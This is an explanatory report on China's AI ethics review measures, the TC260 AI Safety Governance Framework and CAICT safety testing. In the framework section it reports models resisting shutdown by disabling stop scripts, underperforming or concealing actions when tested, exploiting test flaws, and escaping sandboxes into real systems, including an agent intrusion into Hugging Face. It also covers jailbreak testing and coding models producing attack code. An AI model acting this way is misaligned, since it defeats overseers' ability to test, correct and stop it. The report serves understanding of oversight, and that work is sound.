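| Issuing bodies | Eleven, including the culture ministry and the financial regulator | Ten; those two left and the education ministry joined |
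| Principles | Included respect for intellectual property and stronger accountability | Dropped both from the list; added privacy and security |
| Who must have a committee | Organisations with "the necessary prerequisites" | Organisations covered by Article 4 of the 2023 measures |
| Outside service centres | Nothing to stop one centre from handling both reviews of a project | One centre may not handle both |
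| Risk assessment by the applicant | Intended use, misuse and abuse | Expected use; monitoring and emergency plans added |
| Review criteria | Human well-being in the last of five groups; no separate heading for privacy | Six groups, with well-being first and privacy added |
| Penalties | Named the Science and Technology Progress Law | Also names the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

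Most of these changes made the text stricter or clearer. For example, an organisation that lacked the means to set up a committee could have read the draft as permission to go without one. The change to the risk assessment loosened the requirements, and it is probably the most important change in the table for safety. The draft would have required developers to consider what a malicious user might do with the system. The final text requires them to assess only the risks from the system's expected application. A committee can still ask about misuse when it weighs a project's risks against its benefits, but the applicant does not have to raise it.

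### How a review works

Under Article 4 of the 2023 measures, an AI organisation must have an ethics committee if its research touches "ethically sensitive" areas, a term the article does not define. Other organisations may set one up if they need it. Geopolitechs overstates this duty when it writes that all universities, research institutions and companies developing AI must establish a committee.

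The 2023 measures require a committee to have at least seven members, some of them from outside the organisation. For AI, the members must include experts in the technology, its applications, ethics and law. The organisation provides staff, premises and money, and must ensure that the committee can work independently.

An organisation that has no ethics committee, or whose committee cannot carry out the review adequately, can commission a service centre to do it. Provincial authorities and national ministries may set up these centres at existing institutions, with full-time specialist staff. Researchers without an employer must use a service centre.

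The project leader submits an application in three parts. The first is a project plan covering the purpose, funding, algorithms, data sources, test methods, expected products and intended users. The second is a risk assessment, with measures for monitoring, prevention and emergencies. The third is a signed promise to respect AI ethics and research integrity.

Under the general procedure, at least five committee members from the different specialisms meet to discuss the application. They can invite outside advisers, who do not vote. Article 15 sets out what they examine:

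- Well-being: whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- Fairness: whether the choice of training data and the design of the system are reasonable, and whether the developer has taken steps against bias and "algorithmic exploitation".
- Control: whether the system can cope with extreme conditions and interference, whether users can direct it and intervene, and whether there are plans for monitoring and emergencies.
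- Transparency: whether the developer discloses the system's purpose, logic and risks, and uses effective techniques to make it explainable.
- Traceability: whether logs record what happens to data, algorithms and models at each stage, and whether the staff are qualified.
- Privacy: whether the developer protects private data at every step from collection to use.

None of these criteria has a threshold, so the members must decide for themselves what counts as a "reasonable" choice of training data. Under the testing standard for chatbots, by contrast, testers count unsafe answers and apply a set pass rate.

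The committee has 30 calendar days from accepting the application to approve the project, send it back for revision or refuse it. It can extend this period in complex cases. The Chinese text requires another review of a project sent back for revision, although Geopolitechs translates this outcome as "approval after modification". An applicant who disagrees with the decision has three working days to appeal to the same committee or centre, which must decide again within seven working days if it finds the appeal well founded. After approval, the committee generally reviews the project at least once a year and can suspend or end it.

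Two committee members can handle a case under a simplified procedure if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, if an approved plan has changed only slightly, or if a follow-up review finds no major adjustments. If there is any doubt or disagreement, the case returns to the general procedure. In a public emergency, the committee should generally decide within 72 hours, or within 36 hours if experts convened by the government must also review the project.

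Those experts review three kinds of AI research and development. The first is systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health, which would include many brain-computer interfaces. The second is algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide "social consciousness". The third is highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with safety or health risks. Central state enterprises and institutions directly under central bodies apply to the responsible ministry, and everyone else applies to the province. The experts have 30 days to judge whether the first review followed the rules and reached a reasonable result. The committee then bases its final decision on their opinion, and follow-up reviews take place at least every six months.

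### A recommendation system under review

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou runs a short-video app and wants to build a new model to choose the news clips each user sees. The project leader explains in the application how the model will rank clips, where the viewing data come from and how the company will test the results. In the risk assessment, the company might warn that the model could favour inflammatory clips because they hold attention. As a safeguard, it could offer to watch for surges in such clips and switch back to the old model if one occurs.

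When the company's committee meets, it might ask whether the viewing data underrepresent older users, whether staff can override the ranking during a riot or a flood, and whether they could use the logs to trace why a false story had spread. If the committee is satisfied, it gives preliminary approval within 30 days.

Because the model can influence public opinion, the company then applies to the responsible department of Zhejiang province for the expert review, which takes up to another 30 days. The committee then makes its final decision. Without extensions or revisions, the whole process takes about two months. The company also registers the project on a national platform and reports on it every year.

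The company can probably skip the provincial expert review. Under Article 26, a project does not need expert review if it is already subject to registration, filing or approval under the rules on synthetic media, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, and if ethics is part of that process. *A Panorama of China's AI Regulations*, by the lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), notes that providers of recommendation algorithms with influence over public opinion must already file them and carry out a security assessment. The same rules require providers to have an ethics review system, so the company would have a good case for the exemption. It would still need its own committee's approval.

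MIIT says the exemption spares companies duplicate work, which is a fair aim, but the two checks come at different times. The experts would examine a model still in development, whereas a provider files a recommendation algorithm within ten working days after the service starts. For the large public platforms with the most influence over opinion, the exemption may remove the only outside review of the design stage. Article 26 does not say who decides whether a project qualifies.

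### Why the industry ministry took over

MIIT's explanation of the measures gives no reason for the change of lead. The most likely reason is the 2023 reorganisation, which had already moved MOST's work on industrialising research to MIIT. Article 29 follows the same logic. MOST coordinates ethics supervision across all the sciences, while MIIT, with other departments, is responsible for AI.

Medicine already had its own ethics review rules. Gu and colleagues report that in February 2023 the National Health Commission issued them for life science and medical research involving people, together with the education and science ministries and the administration of traditional medicine. In medicine, as in AI, the sector's day-to-day regulator wrote the detailed rules. MIIT also had practical advantages for AI, including its standards work, a testing think tank and industry departments in every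 province.

However, MIIT is also responsible for growing the AI industry. Article 1 of the measures lists the industry's healthy development as one of their purposes, and one chapter promises services such as training, risk-assessment tools and help for small companies. This role could make committees more competent and companies more willing to cooperate with them, but it could also make MIIT reluctant to let ethics review delay a project it wants to succeed.

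The other signatories also had reasons to join. CAC, which was not a signatory in 2023, gains protection for its registration system because Article 26 defers to CAC's procedures where the two overlap. NDRC signed second, which suits its role as coordinator of AI policy, and it can monitor the costs to industry. Every signatory that runs a sector also supervises ethics review there, so the central bank gains a say over AI in finance, and the health and agriculture authorities keep theirs in their own sectors. The education ministry was added late, which makes sense because the measures apply to universities. MOST still runs the overall ethics system and draws up the list for expert review jointly with MIIT.

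CAC was listed second among the issuers in the draft and eighth in the final text. The change may reflect protocol rather than a demotion, because the draft used CAC's Party name and the final text used its government name.

On 17 July 2026, MIIT also oversaw the release of an *International AI Ethics Governance Action Plan* at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Xinhua, the plan calls on countries to grade AI risks and apply ethics throughout a system's life. MIIT has promised to carry out the plan with international organisations and to help developing countries build up their own ethics governance.

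### How well the committees work

MIIT began applying the measures through a trial. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the trial begins in provinces that already have national pilot zones for AI, and names algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the growing risks. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* adds that the ministry wants technical tools, a database of cases in which AI raised ethical risks, and more than five new standards.

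There is little public evidence of results. Companies normally do not disclose their committees' refusals, and official announcements describe institutions and plans more than decisions. The government should know more, because organisations must register their committees and high-risk projects on the national platform. They must also submit annual reports, but the measures do not require anyone to publish these.

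Medicine has had ethics committees for much longer, with mixed results. Zhang (2026), in *AI与伦理*, quotes Liu Junrong, who directs an institute at Guangzhou Medical University, as saying that ethics committees vary widely in ability between institutions. Committee members do not always know the technologies they review, and Liu wants committees to hire independent advisers when they lack an expert. Liu also warns researchers against following the rules only in form once they have approval. AI companies have far less practice with such reviews than hospitals do, so their committees are unlikely to be doing better.

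The missing thresholds make ethics review harder. Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in November 2026 that science and technology ethics has consensus but lacks action. She blamed principles without concrete yardsticks and rules that change more slowly than the technology, Liu Yin reported in *Science and Technology Daily* (2026). Jiang was speaking at the first conference of the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics, which plans to work on guidelines and standards. The society opened on 27 November 2026, Xinhua reported, more than four years after the 2022 Opinions called for it.

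Geopolitechs takes the review process more seriously, calling it close to an administrative approval and comparing it with the continuing oversight of medicines. The committees' formal powers support this view. A committee can refuse a project or halt one already under way, and for the most sensitive projects it must take account of outside experts. Even a lenient committee makes engineers write down the risks and their emergency plans. If the system later causes harm, a court or regulator could use that file to establish what the company knew.

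Unlike a drug company, which needs the consent of a state regulator, an AI developer needs the consent of a committee that it appoints and pays for. The project leader also judges first whether the work is risky enough to need a review. If the leader wrongly decides that it is not, the error may go unnoticed.

The measures are also weak on penalties. SESEC notes that they set none of their own and rely on existing laws. A company that skips its review but breaks no rule on data or cybersecurity would mainly risk penalties under the Science and Technology Progress Law, which lets the authorities stop unethical research, recover public money and bar the people responsible from state-funded projects for a time. This is a serious threat to a university laboratory that depends on grants, but much less of one to a company that pays for its own research.

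Ethics review is therefore likely to restrain universities, hospitals and state institutes more than private AI companies, which face a harder test when they register with CAC. The pilot's standards could narrow this gap if they give committees measurable criteria.

They would also have to cover the dangers of the most capable models. The criteria on control address part of this problem by requiring that users be able to intervene in a system's operation. But a general-purpose model that a company trains for its own use does not clearly belong in any of the three categories for expert review. The company's own committee might be the only body to examine such a model before use, even if it could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and the application would not have to mention that risk.

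## The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a catalogue of risks and countermeasures that the cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published every September since 2024. It includes autonomous cyberattacks, help with building weapons and models that escape human control, dangers that chatbot registration and ethics review largely leave out. The framework is voluntary, so its effect depends on what standards drafters and regulators later adopt from it.

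TC260 released the three versions on 9 September 2024, 15 September 2025 and 14 September 2026, each during China's national cybersecurity week. The internet regulator, CAC, guided the work throughout, but the organisations doing it changed. CAC's notice on version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, credits the emergency response team CNCERT with organising the drafting. The notice on version 3.0, in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), instead names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and CAC's data and technology support centre. Companies and universities also took part. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that the acknowledgments in version 2.0 include Alibaba and Huawei.

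### How the framework matches risks to remedies

The framework sorts risks by source. Inherent risks lie in the technology itself, such as a model that nobody can explain or training data that an attacker has poisoned. Application risks arise when people use AI badly or for harmful ends such as scams. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, including lost jobs, pressure on electricity supplies and, at the extreme, AI that is no longer under human control.

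For each class, TC260 recommends technical measures for developers, service providers and users to carry out. It also recommends governance measures, such as laws, testing systems and training for specialists, which are mainly the responsibility of government and industry bodies. The last part of the framework gives practical safety guidelines.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
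|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Inherent and application | Derivative risks added | Same three, with revised contents |
| Loss of control | A future possibility | Also the subject of a new governing principle | Related behaviour by existing models added |
| Grading | A general call to grade AI systems | Three factors and five risk levels | The same three factors |
| AI agents | No separate group of risks | No separate group of risks | Their own group of risks and an appendix |
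| Safety guidelines | By role, such as developer or user | By stage of the system's life | By stage of the system's life |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks in two classes of 13, although Geopolitechs attributes all three classes to this version. The last risk listed is that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to "seize control from humans".

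A table at the end of version 1.0 matches every risk to numbered countermeasures. For loss of control, the technical countermeasure is to equip AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors with effective emergency controls. These controls would help if a hospital's AI malfunctioned, but would do much less against a model that had already copied itself to computers elsewhere.

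The measure for cyberattacks is a worse match for the risk. To address the risk that people will use AI to find vulnerabilities and write malicious code, TC260 lists protecting the model from tampering while it runs, but a criminal does not need to tamper with a model to use it this way. The weapons provisions fit their risk better. TC260 tells developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training, remove features that people might abuse and trace the system's end users.

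In version 1.0, TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities exceed a threshold, as well as those used in specific industries, and requiring protection from design to maintenance. As written, this measure would have extended regulation well beyond chatbots. It would have covered a powerful model that a company kept for its own use, which CAC's registration procedure does not cover.

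### What changed in 2025

According to Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, TC260 said it issued the second version because AI had advanced "beyond expectation". It cited reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and small but capable open-source models that almost anyone could run.

TC260 used the new class of derivative risks to discuss AI's effects on society as a whole. Version 1.0 had mentioned changing views of employment in one vague sentence. In version 2.0, TC260 wrote that AI was reducing the value of labour and causing a marked fall in demand for traditional work. It also raised the disorderly construction of computing centres, which consume electricity, land and water, and users' emotional dependence on human-like products. CAC addressed emotional dependence in its rules on AI companions the following year.

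The discussion of weapons became more specific. Sheehan and Singer call it perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that training a modern AI model inevitably takes in knowledge with military uses. Version 1.0 had already described the weapons risk and advised filtering training data. The new text explained that the danger arises because models learn basic weapons science from broad training data and can add to that knowledge through retrieval tools, which let them look up documents while answering. Filtering the training data does not affect the documents a model retrieves later.

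TC260 also rewrote the passage on loss of control to say that a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence could come before AI began acquiring resources and seeking power. Version 2.0 added a fifth governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", a year before version 3.0 appeared. In a new appendix on trustworthy AI, TC260 put human control first and called for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, it suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control", a simple means of stopping a system.

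These are specific technical measures, unlike the general call for emergency controls in 2024. They work only if the system cannot interfere with its own off switch, which version 3.0 calls into doubt.

### Version 3.0 and models that resist control

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens with the shift from AI that answers questions to AI that carries out tasks. In the preface, TC260 also says that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development, as models and algorithms learn, optimise and improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the pace and direction of this development will exceed what people can foresee and control. The earlier versions treated runaway AI only as a future possibility.

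The principle on loss of control now begins with agents whose behaviour goes out of control. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. The introduction to the principles adds a commitment to study common guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. TC260 also names the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, as a platform for international work on safety.

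The most striking addition is a box on "unintended autonomous behaviour". Citing industry reports, TC260 describes models that kept working after being ordered to shut down, in some cases by changing or disabling the script meant to stop them. It also describes models that recognised they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a better result. Others exploited flaws in the test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real systems.

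TC260 names no company or model, but the last description fits a July 2026 incident in which escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) mentions both this intrusion and an August incident at Britain's AI Security Institute. There, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a test sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a system away from the outside world. Chinese officials therefore have reason to worry about domestic models as well as American ones.

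The box relies on industry reports, so it adds little to the evidence that such behaviour occurs. It is important because TC260 put it under the inherent risks of models, where deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing instructions are now listed with false answers and malicious inputs. TC260 thus treats these behaviours as present technical faults that engineers can test for and standards can address. The more remote possibility that AI will break free of human control remains among the derivative risks.

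This also creates a difficulty for the framework, which relies heavily on testing. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less valid. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may pass by behaving well only during the test.

### Agents, robots and autonomous cyberattack

Version 3.0 puts the risks of AI agents in a separate group of application risks. A few months earlier, Chinese authorities had defined agents in a joint policy document as systems with "autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution" (translation by the newsletter Sinocism).

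TC260 divides the risks of agents into four. Suppose a provincial power company lets an agent forecast demand, reroute electricity between lines and tell power stations to change their output. The four risks might look like this:

- Identity and permissions: an attacker steals the agent's credentials, or the company has given it access to more switches than it needs.
- Reasoning and planning: the agent misunderstands an instruction to reduce costs and cuts the reserve that protects the grid against a power station failure.
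- Tools and execution: a weather service that the agent consults returns false data, and the agent schedules too little power for a cold night.
- Memory: someone plants a false record of how a line behaves, and the agent relies on it for weeks.

An ordinary chatbot could make the second mistake too, but an engineer would read its advice before anyone acted on it. The grid agent carries out its own plan, so the mistake affects the power lines directly.

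The second appendix of the third version is an "agentic AI risk management framework". It runs to nine pages in Chinese, while the appendices on grading and trustworthy AI run to three and two. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, sees the attention to agents and robots as a structural change in AI governance. Wen argues in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that in the internet era people carried information from the physical world into cyberspace, whereas agents' actions in cyberspace now affect the physical world.

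This connection is most obvious in robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, which TC260 calls "embodied intelligence". Glare, an obstruction or a deliberately misleading signal can distort what such a system perceives, and a wrong judgment by its model can then injure someone in a factory or operating theatre. Robots that care for people or keep them company can also cause psychological harm, and it may be unclear who is responsible. When many machines work together, a fault in one can spread through a warehouse or a fleet of vehicles.

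TC260 has expanded its treatment of cyberattacks into three risks. First, AI lets people with little skill carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language. Second, defences that look for known patterns may fail against attacks that keep changing. Third, an agent given a legitimate task may break into another system on its own because that helps it finish the task. In a second box, TC260 writes that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, broken through the limits of test environments and connected to outside networks.

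An agent could cause harm even if its user asked for something harmless. The company running it would therefore have to monitor what the agent does and limit which networks it can reach, as well as block malicious requests.

### Export controls as a safety risk

Version 3.0 includes a foreign policy complaint among the inherent risks of computing facilities. TC260 accuses "individual countries" of using technology monopolies and export controls to hold back others' development and maliciously cut the global AI supply chain. It names no country, but the United States is the obvious target, given its controls on advanced chips.

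TC260 made a similar accusation in 2024, when it listed chips, software and tools as the supplies at risk. The 2026 text adds services, which would cover cloud computing and access to foreign models.

The framework lists an export ban among AI's inherent risks, beside software bugs and faulty chips. This is odd, because a ban is a government's decision and not a defect in the technology. The classification makes more sense in Chinese, because *anquan*, the word translated as "safety" in the title, also means security, including secure supplies. A hospital has a safety problem if its AI system stops working because a foreign supplier has withdrawn. Even so, a foreign official who wants to talk about loss of control may find that export controls come up too, because the same document includes them.

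The passage also affects China's policy on open-source models. In version 1.0, TC260 recommended open-source technology and the joint development of chips and software to secure the supply chain. Strict limits on open models would therefore weaken one of TC260's own remedies for dependence on foreign suppliers.

### Grading the power-grid agent

The grading method, introduced in 2025 and covered in appendix 1 of version 3.0, is meant to match the strength of safety measures to the size of the risk. It uses three factors: what the system is for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the five resulting levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

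For the power-grid agent, the first factor counts heavily towards a high grade, because a blackout can stop hospitals, trains and water pumps. The second depends on how much the agent can work out and do without people, and the third on how many households and businesses the system serves. A regulator might grade different versions of the agent as follows.

| Version of the agent | Area served | Possible grade |
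|---|---|---|
| Forecasts demand; engineers make every decision | One district | Moderate |
| Proposes changes; engineers approve each one | One province | Considerable |
| Reroutes power on its own | One province | Major |
| Reroutes power on its own | Most of the country | Extremely serious |

These grades are only an illustration. Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as relatively high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and report that TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt it. The energy authorities would therefore have to decide where "considerable" ends and "major" begins, and two sectors could grade similar systems differently.

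The grid company in the third row would need strong controls. Across its versions, the framework suggests an emergency stop, narrow permissions, regular audits and the ability to return quickly to manual operation. The last may be the hardest to maintain, because engineers who rarely run the grid by hand will lose practice.

The method suits a system with one clear purpose. A general-purpose model is harder to grade because it may help with both homework and cyberattacks. If a laboratory keeps its strongest model in-house, the scale of use is small and there may be no defined application, so only the intelligence factor would point to a high grade. The European Union's AI Act also sorts AI systems into tiers, and ISACA's *Navigating Global AI Governance* lists four, beginning with prohibited systems. China's highest grade, by contrast, describes risk and does not ban anything.

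### How a recommendation becomes an obligation

The framework's remedies can become requirements in stages. TC260 first names a risk and a remedy, then turns the remedy into a technical standard. A regulator then makes the standard mandatory or relies on it when approving products, as CAC did with the chatbot test.

TC260 released its first draft list of standards in January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework. Sheehan and Singer report that standards on labelling AI-generated content were final and in force within the next nine months. They cite this speed as a reason to expect China to turn its framework into binding requirements much faster than the United States has done with its voluntary guidance, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework.

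The labelling standard is weak evidence of the framework's influence, however. Version 1.0 called for visible and hidden labels, but CAC had regulated synthetic media since 2022 and already wanted them, so the standard might well have appeared without the framework. A binding standard on loss of control would be better evidence, because no older CAC rule requires one.

The voluntary grading method could come to have legal consequences. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications. If the standard becomes final, a sector regulator could refer to it in a rule and require stricter tests for companies' high-graded applications in that sector.

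TC260 has also created a working group, WG9, whose standards work is another way of putting the framework into practice. WG9's emergency-response guideline follows up on version 1.0's request for emergency plans and drills, and in 2026 the group added a report on agent security. Neither document is binding by itself, but both are more practical than a list of risks because companies and inspectors can check a company's plans against them.

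CAC and other bodies addressed agents separately, in the joint policy document of May 2026. The Straits Times reports that the document asks developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. It also reports that the document says users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions, and lists "operational loss of control" among the security risks. For the power company, a final say could mean approving each change or only being able to cancel one. The difference matters a lot when an agent makes hundreds of decisions an hour.

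Industry associations can write standards too. Tang Ning, an executive director of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, describes this route in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report. Users and security firms would first agree on an association standard, which could later become an industry or national one. This would bring in practical experience but also let companies shape the requirements they must meet.

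Regulators can also use the framework without waiting for a standard. Wen told the state broadcaster China Central Television, in the interview that China Daily excerpted, that version 3.0 is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee companies. A company breaks no law by ignoring the framework, but regulators may ask it to explain why it did so.

### Real concern or a declaration

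Foreign readers disagree about whether the framework is diplomacy or a plan for China itself. Sheehan and Singer find evidence for both readings in version 2.0. The text refers to the government's Global AI Governance Initiative, calls for cooperation and comes with an official English translation, which suggest a foreign audience. But TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the United Nations General Assembly, where China presented a different AI initiative. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. This is the better reading, because a call for companies to draft a grading standard followed ten days later, which suggests that the framework was meant to be put into practice.

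If the audience is domestic, the passages on extreme risk probably reflect real concern. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official commentary that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy. Political leaders have since used similar language. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", and TC260 used nearly the same words in its loss-of-control principle two months later. The detail in version 3.0 is stronger evidence of concern than this slogan, because someone in the drafting group had evidently followed the research on shutdown resistance and hidden abilities.

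Concern about loss of control may vary among Chinese institutions. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, ranks the risk lower than TC260 does. Concern about political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and Sheehan and Singer do not expect that to change.

Critics have a stronger case against the remedies. In version 2.0, TC260 observed that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Its countermeasure was to strengthen the assessment of flaws that pass from one model to the next. Sheehan and Singer call this "unsatisfying". It also does little to address the problem, because an assessment may find a defect that a developer overlooked but will not stop a criminal who wants the model to be harmful.

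In version 3.0, TC260 is more candid that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that the developer cannot repair every copy afterwards. It also criticises closed models because their makers alone design the safety rules, which outsiders can hardly audit and customers cannot adjust. Both criticisms are fair, though the second mostly affects American companies, which sell the leading closed models.

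The third version also goes further on remedies, at least on paper. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a reprint of Wen's television interview, the interviewer says it sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models and prohibits certain conduct. Because the framework is voluntary, violating these prohibitions carries no penalty. They may still influence a Chinese company that wants to stay on good terms with CAC, but not an anonymous user abroad who has already downloaded the model.

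Geopolitechs takes a more favorable view of the framework's progress. It calls version 1.0 a declaration and version 2.0 an operating manual, citing measures such as kill switches, ways to return to an earlier version of a model and checks on outside tools. The change to guidelines for each stage of a system's life supports this view, since an engineer can act on an instruction to check a tool before deployment. But people also need the means to follow the manual, and one of the officials involved has pointed out that some of these are missing.

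Wang Zhiwei is a division head at CAC's data and technology support centre, which helped draft version 3.0. In 央广网's report, Wang says China urgently needs routine professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to check the strength of safety guardrails. These are basic checks, and TC260's 2024 list already included most of the risks they address.

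Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, another of the drafting bodies, describes the intended solution in the same report. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would review them and make spot checks. Testing would continue throughout a system's life, and the tests would change with the technology. This would be a clear improvement on a single test before launch. Companies, third parties and regulators would still have to deal with models that behave differently under observation, and the outside testers and inspectors would need enough access and expertise to notice this behavior.

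## Safety testing by the industry ministry and its think tank

The industry ministry (MIIT) has an institute, CAICT, that tests AI models as a third party. CAICT has evaluated AI products since 2018 and has run a safety benchmark for large models since April 2024. Companies take part voluntarily, and CAICT cannot keep a model off the market. But it has published figures on how readily Chinese models help with cyberattacks, which are not among the 31 risks covered by the registration tests.

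### Who runs the tests and how companies enter

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a study of Chinese institutions that resemble foreign AI safety institutes, describes two other bodies through which CAICT works. One is an MIIT laboratory for AI evaluation, housed within CAICT. The other is the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a CAICT-led association of several hundred companies and research institutions. The alliance's safety committee developed the AI Safety Benchmark with CAICT. CAICT also runs the tests, and many of the tested companies belong to the alliance it leads.

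CAICT invited Chinese companies to register their models for the first batch of its 2026 safety evaluations. It planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter. Companies have a commercial reason to enter because they can show a good score to potential customers. By March 2024, CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei and Baidu, though not all of these evaluations concerned safety.

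The safety benchmark is part of a larger platform called Fangsheng, which also measures what models can do. CAICT names models in its capability rankings. IT之家's *中国信通院12月大模型评测* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first in the December 2026 round and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. The only Chinese model in the top ten was MiniMax's M4, in tenth place.

CAICT is evidently willing to publish a ranking unfavorable to Chinese industry. Yet ChinAI found that most of the safety results in CAICT's November 2025 research report were anonymous. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to submit models that might do badly, but a hospital or bank can't use anonymous results to choose between models.

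### Testing answers

The first round of safety tests, in early 2024, covered eight models, including Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Meta's Llama 2. CAICT named the models but did not disclose which model received which score. The round used 7,343 questions in 12 categories, among them personal information, gender bias, violent content, dangerous chemicals and "anti-human tendencies". The whole benchmark had 400,000 questions in Chinese and also covered politically sensitive content.

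CAICT gave each model two scores. The responsibility score was the share of questions that the model answered accurately and appropriately. The safety score also counted refusals as successes. A model that answered 700 of 1,000 questions well, refused 200 and answered 100 badly would score 70 per cent for responsibility and 90 per cent for safety. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score and zero for responsibility, so customers would need to see both scores.

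In August 2024 CAICT added attack methods to the test, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. This made the test more realistic, since people who want harmful output usually keep trying after a model refuses.

The benchmark's update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucinations. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that a separate CAICT report on governance included hallucination results for 15 models, all with rates above 10 per cent. Ding at first concluded that the benchmark had narrowed, but withdrew this criticism after finding CAICT's tests of coding models.

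CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group also tested what DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 writes before it answers. They found that 6 per cent of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. A test that examined only final answers could miss this content, which CAICT called a new type of content security risk.

### The coding models

In July 2025 CAICT released safety evaluations of 15 open-source coding models from three companies: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT was concerned that such models could make large cyberattacks possible with little human involvement. It tested for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware, in three kinds of task:

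- Text to code: the user describes a program in ordinary language and the model writes it. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40 per cent of the time.
- Code to code: the user supplies a program and asks the model to rewrite it. The models resisted malicious rewriting in 53.7 per cent of tests.
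- Code to text: the model explains a program. The models made errors here too, but CAICT saw less potential for misuse.

Overall, CAICT rated one of the 15 models a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. If a "controllable" or low rating counts as having adequate safeguards, four models had them. Concordia AI likewise concludes that most of the models lacked sufficient protection against misuse in cyberattacks.

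These figures measure how often a model agreed to help and produced something that worked, not how often an attacker would get into a defended network, which also involves finding a target, combining several weaknesses and avoiding detection. PACEbench, a benchmark that Shanghai AI Lab and two partners published at about the same time, came closer to measuring this. Seven leading models solved some simple tasks involving a single vulnerability, but none got past real defences such as web application firewalls.

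That reassurance has been out of date since OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The refusal rates that CAICT measured matter more as models become more capable, because a model that complies with harmful requests can then do more damage.

### From chatbots to agents in 2026

CAICT's 2026 tests cover more of the AI industry. The first batch again included coding models, along with development platforms, AI smartphones, agents that automate security work and how much code AI writes on its own. Several of these tests concern a product's quality or its use in cyber defence, so a company could hold a CAICT safety certificate from a test that did not measure dangerous capabilities.

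On 21 April CAICT also began testing "skills", the packaged tools and instructions that let an agent use outside software and data. A weekly industry bulletin, *网信产业动态周报* (2026), reports that the assessment has 15 indicators and more than 70 detailed items, covering whether a skill carries out its task reliably, whether users can control how the agent calls on it, and whether it complies with the rules. Testing skills makes sense because an agent that behaves well by itself can still do harm through a badly made skill.

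An agent's test results also depend on the software framework that runs the model. In the December Fangsheng round, the same model's score on agent tasks varied by as much as 14.5 points between frameworks. CAICT measured performance in that round, but safety results could well vary in the same way. If so, a certificate for an agent would be valid only for the combination of model and framework that CAICT tested.

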